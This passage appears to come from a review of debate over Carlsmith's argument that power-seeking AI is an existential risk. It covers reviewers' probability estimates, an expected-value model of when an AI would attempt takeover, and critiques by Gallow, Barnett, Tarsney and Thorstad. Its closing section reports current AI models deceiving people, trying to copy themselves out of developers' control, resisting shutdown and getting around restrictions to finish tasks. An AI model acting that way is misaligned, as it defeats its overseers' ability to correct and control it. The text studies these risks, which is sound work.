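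If he is right, the world can be fairly safe from people even if they aren't modest or moral. Carlsmith had also listed equally capable opponents as a reason people hold back, but he doubted that this restraint would protect humans from AI. In his reply, he pointed out that chimpanzees have almost no power compared with humans as a whole, even though humans constantly compete with each other and no single human has taken over the world. A group of AI systems could likewise hold each other in check while humans lost any ability to compete with them.

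Carlsmith also thought one AI system might gain a decisive lead. He accepted that anyone who predicts this must explain why no person or institution has taken over the world yet, and thought the question "seems answerable". Advanced AI might bring more powerful technology and faster change, so a modest lead could become a large one.

The chimpanzee example shows that competition among the strong doesn't protect the weak, but it leaves open whether humans would be the weak party. Aschenbrenner expected humans to have specialised AI systems for cyber defence, control over computer chips, and military AIs built to fight rival AIs. He found it implausible that so many systems would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith replied that they might all fail for the same reason if nobody knew how to align APS systems at all. He called most of these defences a temporary fix, but took some comfort from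 the prospect of humans bargaining and trading with misaligned AIs that were not yet extremely powerful.

### Soares's higher estimate

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was "much too low". In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he shortened the argument to three premises, gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and multiplied these to get 77%. He is especially concerned about an AI that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. Such a system would have no equals or punishment to fear, so the external restraints on people would not apply to it. Soares doesn't discuss whether it might have internal restraints.

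Soares also said that strategic awareness didn't matter much to his thinking, although the systems likely to kill us would probably have it. Carlsmith replied that it was "pretty crucial" to the convergence argument, and that he had designed the concept for that purpose. But he suggested that squirrels store nuts for the winter without taking other steps that would help them survive it, and that AlphaStar's clever plans in StarCraft wouldn't carry over to anything else. Perhaps an AI could design advanced technology just as narrowly, without responding to reasons to seek power. Soares agreed that such a method would be extremely valuable, but didn't expect anyone to find one.

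This exchange doesn't explain human restraint, because people are not narrow planners.

Soares used people as evidence for a different point, that selection can go wrong. Like Carlsmith, he gave birth control as an example. He thought it was blind optimism to expect that developers could align AI at the last minute. Carlsmith didn't consider evolution especially strong evidence, because nobody was deliberately steering evolution away from the problem. He gave some probability to AI systems mostly doing what their training teaches them, and not killing people if nobody trains them to.

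### The estimates

The table lists each reviewer's probability for premise 3, where doubts about convergence matter most, and for existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | none given | below 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 30% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 2% |
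| Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | 40% | 5% |
| Nanda | 70% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 12% |
| Lifland | 75% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% |
| Soares | 95% (for a similar claim) | above 77% |

Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner have almost the same total for different reasons. Garfinkel calls premise 3 his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's 40% for that premise, and his total is low because he expects APS systems later, thinks people could probably correct the problem, and doubts that losing control to AI would always be a catastrophe. The anonymous software engineer gives premise 3 twice Carlsmith's probability but has a total of 2%, mainly because they give premise 4 only 10%.

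Even Garfinkel's total depends more on his other answers than on premise 3. If he had given premise 3 a probability of 40%, his total would have been about 1.1%, still far below Carlsmith's 5%. With the same change, Thorstad's total would have been about 0.009%. Levinstein raised the point that people aren't especially power-seeking, but he gave premise 3 a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and his total was more than twice Carlsmith's. He evidently didn't think the point was enough to make the argument fail.

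The method may also have lowered some totals, as one of the draft's early commenters had suspected. Soares calculated that giving every step a probability near 50% produces a total of about 1.5% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to only 0.4%, and said he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. When Good Judgment surveyed the superforecasters, it added a question asking whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly.

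## The argument restated, 2024 to 2026

Carlsmith's convergence thesis had left open when an AI system would choose to seek power, given its other goals and what could go wrong. He took up that question in July 2024 in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which focuses on the extreme case, takeover, though he thinks the same analysis applies to milder cases such as resisting shutdown. He assumes that a system attempting takeover does so because the attempt makes sense from its own point of view, and asks what would have to be true for it to make sense.

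### What a rational takeover requires

Some of the conditions, which Carlsmith calls agential prerequisites, concern planning. The system must be able to make plans, its behaviour in the case at hand must come from planning, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. People often don't, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day. The system must also consider plans for takeover. The goal-content prerequisites are that the system cares about causing some outcome in the world, and looks far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. Taking over the world won't help a system that has five minutes to fetch a coffee if the takeover would take longer than that.

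Most adults meet these conditions to some degree, so human restraint must come mainly from what Carlsmith calls incentives. He compares an AI system's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without taking over. The choice between them depends on five factors, each with a rough human equivalent.

| Factor | What it measures | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
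| Non-takeover satisfaction | How good the best benign alternative is | Being content with one's job and home |
| Ambition | How much the system values having taken over, leaving aside what it did to get there | Having a use for more wealth or office |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | Refusing to lie, steal or kill |
| Success probability | How likely the attempt is to work | Being no more capable than one's rivals |
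| Failed-takeover aversion | How bad a failed attempt would be | Fear of prison or ruin |

Ability, law and ethics were already among Carlsmith's reasons in 2021. Satisfaction and ambition cover people with modest wants, whom he had barely considered then. He also returns to the planner that never thinks of seizing power, and now separates planners that would reject the idea from those that would act on it. Someone sent for coffee doesn't think of conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the plan at once if they did. A sociopath without guilt might not think of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would do it if the idea occurred to him, so the neighbour is safe only while it doesn't.

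Carlsmith gives no formula, but he assumes something close to an expected-value calculation. An attempt is then rational when

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is the chance of success, A is ambition, I is inhibition, F is aversion to failure and S is satisfaction with the best benign alternative. The inequality for the woman and her company combined all the drawbacks into one term. Separating inhibition from aversion to failure matters because greater ability affects them differently.

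In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (February 2025), Carlsmith applies nearly the same factors to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under a false identity. To invent some numbers, suppose she values her present life at 10, the money and life abroad at 50, lying and stealing at −20, and failure at −30. The expected value of stealing is then 0.5 × (50 − 20) − 0.5 × 30, or 0, which is less than 10, so she keeps her job. If she becomes good enough at hacking to have a 99% chance of success, the expected value rises to 29.4, and she steals. But if she hates lying and stealing enough to value them at −45, it is only 4.65 even with a 99% chance, and she stays honest.

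### Why the argument depends on easy takeover

Carlsmith uses these factors to restate what he calls the classic argument, which he finds in the work of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. In this argument, developers will build systems that meet the planning and goal conditions because a good assistant or employee has to meet them. Some of these systems will be able to take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success and by a very wide variety of methods.

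The inequality then reduces to A > S. With p close to 1, failure hardly matters. With many routes available, the system can probably find one that avoids whatever it is unwilling to do, so I falls towards 0. A system that refuses to lie, for example, might take over without saying anything it counts as a lie. The system therefore only has to like the results of takeover slightly better than its best alternative, and control of the world would help with almost any lasting goal.

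Bostrom describes an AI that is supposed to make at least one paper clip, and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. Carlsmith finds the example's silliness instructive, because it shows that Bostrom imagines takeover having almost no downside for the AI. Even a 1% risk of being shut down and losing the paper clip would make the plan much less appealing, because an AI already 99.9% sure of its paper clip could gain at most 0.1 percentage points of certainty by taking over.

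An AI that could take over easily might still choose not to. Someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom but not want to take it if that would reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. Someone who wants to make a paper clip and also to spend the week with their family may not leave home for a month of conquest. One could reply that the AI would be powerful enough to take the kingdom intact, or to conquer without leaving home, but Carlsmith points out that this makes an already extreme assumption more extreme.

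No human has ever been able to take over the world easily and by many routes, so human restraint can't directly test this version of the argument. Human restraint is better evidence about systems that might fail if they tried to take over, or that have only a few routes open to them. All five factors matter for those systems, and Carlsmith thinks that even fairly imprecise training against deceiving or harming people might sometimes block those routes. He also thinks these weaker systems matter a great deal, because people could use them for research and security work that makes later systems safer.

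### The exchange in the comments

A critic commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* wrote that the 2021 report did not appear to discuss the costs and benefits a misaligned AI would weigh before attempting takeover. The critic quoted several others who, they said, had been pointing this out for a long time. Carlsmith replied that this wasn't quite right, citing the billion-dollar passage and section 4.3 of the report, where Bob the contractor has little reason to steal from the company. The critic retracted the comment and apologised for mischaracterising the report.

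But in the same reply, Carlsmith called the report's discussion of instrumental convergence "one of the weakest parts", and he added citations to earlier critics, including Garfinkel and Thorstad. He still considers it reasonable to infer misaligned power-seeking on some inputs from misaligned behaviour on some inputs. However, predicting power-seeking on the inputs a system will actually receive requires judging how hard it is to control the system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances well enough to prevent it. He had attempted this in Section 4.3, which he now described as "more of a catalog of challenges than a direct argument". For systems that don't have many very easy routes to takeover, he didn't think there was "a very clean argument" for expecting problematic power-seeking, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

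So the critic was wrong about what the report contained, but right that something was missing. For all but the most powerful systems, whether one accepts premise 3 depends on how serious one thinks the difficulties on that list are.

### Wealth that isn't worth the trouble

One critic quoted in the comments was the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose paper *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Likewise, an AI that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first, because you would wait longer for the milk.

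Carlsmith had used almost the same example in 2021, and his five factors already include the point. He answers that downsides and risks matter less as takeover becomes easier. Replying to a similar suggestion, Gallow argues that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so to assume that a superintelligence would face only small downsides is to assume something about its desires. If intelligence is compatible with any desires, as Bostrom holds, we can't know this by reasoning alone. Gallow seems right about inhibitions, which depend entirely on what the system minds doing. Time and the risk of failure are different, because a more capable system can usually get the same thing faster and more reliably, whatever it wants.

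Gallow also asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would lean towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He finds no such general tendency to seek survival, self-improvement or resources.

### Trade and law instead of takeover

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, argued in January 2024 that even an agent able to take over the world would probably do better not to. An agent that wanted paper clips, for example, could work within "a system of compromise, trade, and law" and get rich enough to buy lots of them. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* develops the same argument, saying that war is wasteful and that everyone whose goals a takeover would hinder, including other AIs, has a reason to fight back. The commenter adds that if powerful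 agents with different values had good reason to overthrow one another, history would contain far more attempts than it does.

In Carlsmith's terms, trade raises S, while war lowers the left side of the inequality. He can therefore accept much of this for systems that might fail. For a system that could take over with almost no risk or effort, the restated argument requires only that takeover be slightly better than trade. The commenter also replied to this, saying that as takeover becomes easier, its benefits relative to compromise can shrink. This could happen if a very strong agent could get most of what it wanted by bargaining. The system would still have some reason to take over to get the rest, unless its inhibitions or its other wants outweighed the difference.

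Most people live by trade and law, as Barnett's argument would predict, but most people also deal with others of roughly their own strength. The historical record is much less comforting where one side was far stronger, as in the European conquest of the Americas. Another commenter objected that law might not protect humans even if AI systems obeyed it, because the systems could lobby to legalise heat pollution from robot factories on the ocean floor and then boil the oceans without breaking the law.

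### Tarsney on when power-seeking is predictable

In his 2025 paper, Tarsney asks how much we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. He imagines the agent moving through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. At any point it can bring about a certain set of lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes), and it has more power when that set is larger. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its goals are random. The agent is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, no pattern of preferences is impossible, and it isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

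A random agent is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers every lottery the other does and some more. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk to get it. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will tend to do.

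His proof works for any number of outcomes, but four are enough to illustrate it. Suppose an agent can either veto one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that values only one outcome, also at 1, gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

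The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent of this kind would prefer anything else to it, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. It may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up "a quiet, carefree, private life". This fits Carlsmith's emphasis on easy takeover, and it makes human restraint unsurprising, since nobody can get anything like absolute power.

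Tarsney's model leaves out any aversion to seeking power as such, though this aversion is a large part of what restrains people. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to power-seeking than attracted to it. But developers know something about the systems they train, and they can try to instil the aversion. Tarsney doesn't claim the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

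### Thorstad on the thesis the argument needs

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad says Carlsmith's argument depends on a strong thesis, that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He calls this thesis Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Ordinary misalignment isn't enough to support it. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. For the argument to work, AI systems must care far too little about avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or value something else enough to outweigh that concern.

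Thorstad doubts that errors in training will go that far. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what an AI would do with real power. Carlsmith already expected advanced systems to understand what people want, but worried that they might not care.

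Thorstad is more persuasive about the formal results of Turner and colleagues, who argue that most possible goals favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. His counterexample replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting method, most agents should prefer Dreamland to a smaller set of options in the real world. Anyone who finds this absurd has to accept that we can learn little from counting possible goals about what a trained agent will do.

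Thorstad criticizes the 2021 argument and its shorter 2025 version, but doesn't discuss the 2024 restatement. The restatement requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to hold only for intelligent agents that can take over very easily, not for intelligent agents in general. But Thorstad's remark that most people find world domination unappealing still applies. If someone finds it unappealing even when it would take no effort and carry no risk, then A is below S, and the argument fails for that person. An AI that was content without power would be safe for the same reason, but the restated argument assumes that few systems with long-term goals would be content without it.

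### The human comparison in Carlsmith's 2025 essays

The shorter version of the report keeps the six premises, but Carlsmith develops the comparison with people mainly in his essays from the same year. In February 2025 he admitted that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He then used people as a model for making AI safe. He writes that we don't ask our fellow humans to be trustworthy with unlimited power, and asks, "who among us is worthy of such trust?" Societies prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He wants developers to combine the same two methods by limiting what AI systems can do and shaping their motivations.

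Humans keep one another in check, but Carlsmith doesn't expect it to be as easy to keep AI systems in check. He thinks we may well avoid a situation in which one superintelligent system could easily take over alone, but his optimism depends on other powerful AI systems restraining it. Those systems could join it, or stop obeying humans for reasons of their own.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith asks whether a safe AI needs human-like motives at all. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange drives that will lead them to destroy us. Carlsmith grants that the drives may well be strange, but argues that an AI doesn't need perfect long-term goals if it reliably refuses to seek power in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He imagines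 an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain other cases. Such an AI could still be safe if the differences never mattered in practice. This standard is close to practical PS-alignment. He also notes that people don't fully share one another's values and resist being killed or brainwashed, yet aren't trying to wipe out humanity.

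The argument from easy takeover limits this reassurance. Carlsmith observes that if a system has enough routes to power, the classic argument implies that it will take over even if it conforms perfectly to human moral ideals, by finding a route that those ideals permit. An AI with a human conscience would then be no safer from this problem than one with a strange substitute. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about systems with fewer routes, but still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power.

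### Evidence from current models

By the time Carlsmith wrote that essay, AI systems had already deceived people, tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control and resisted shutdown. He thought they mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as completing a task or being helpful, and he had yet to see an especially worrying case of one going rogue in pursuit of strange long-term goals. Suppose a model is told not to use a certain website, and finds a way around the block to finish its task. That would be evidence of weak inhibition, because the restriction should have stopped it. It would be much weaker evidence of ambition, because a model can get past an obstacle to finish a task without wanting control of the world. Good behaviour in low-stakes cases is also weak evidence about ambition, because the system has little to gain from power in those cases. We also can't work out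 from a list of incidents how often a model breaks restrictions unless we know how many times it met one and stopped. Carlsmith similarly complains that people worried about alignment often count the bad cases as evidence but not the good ones.
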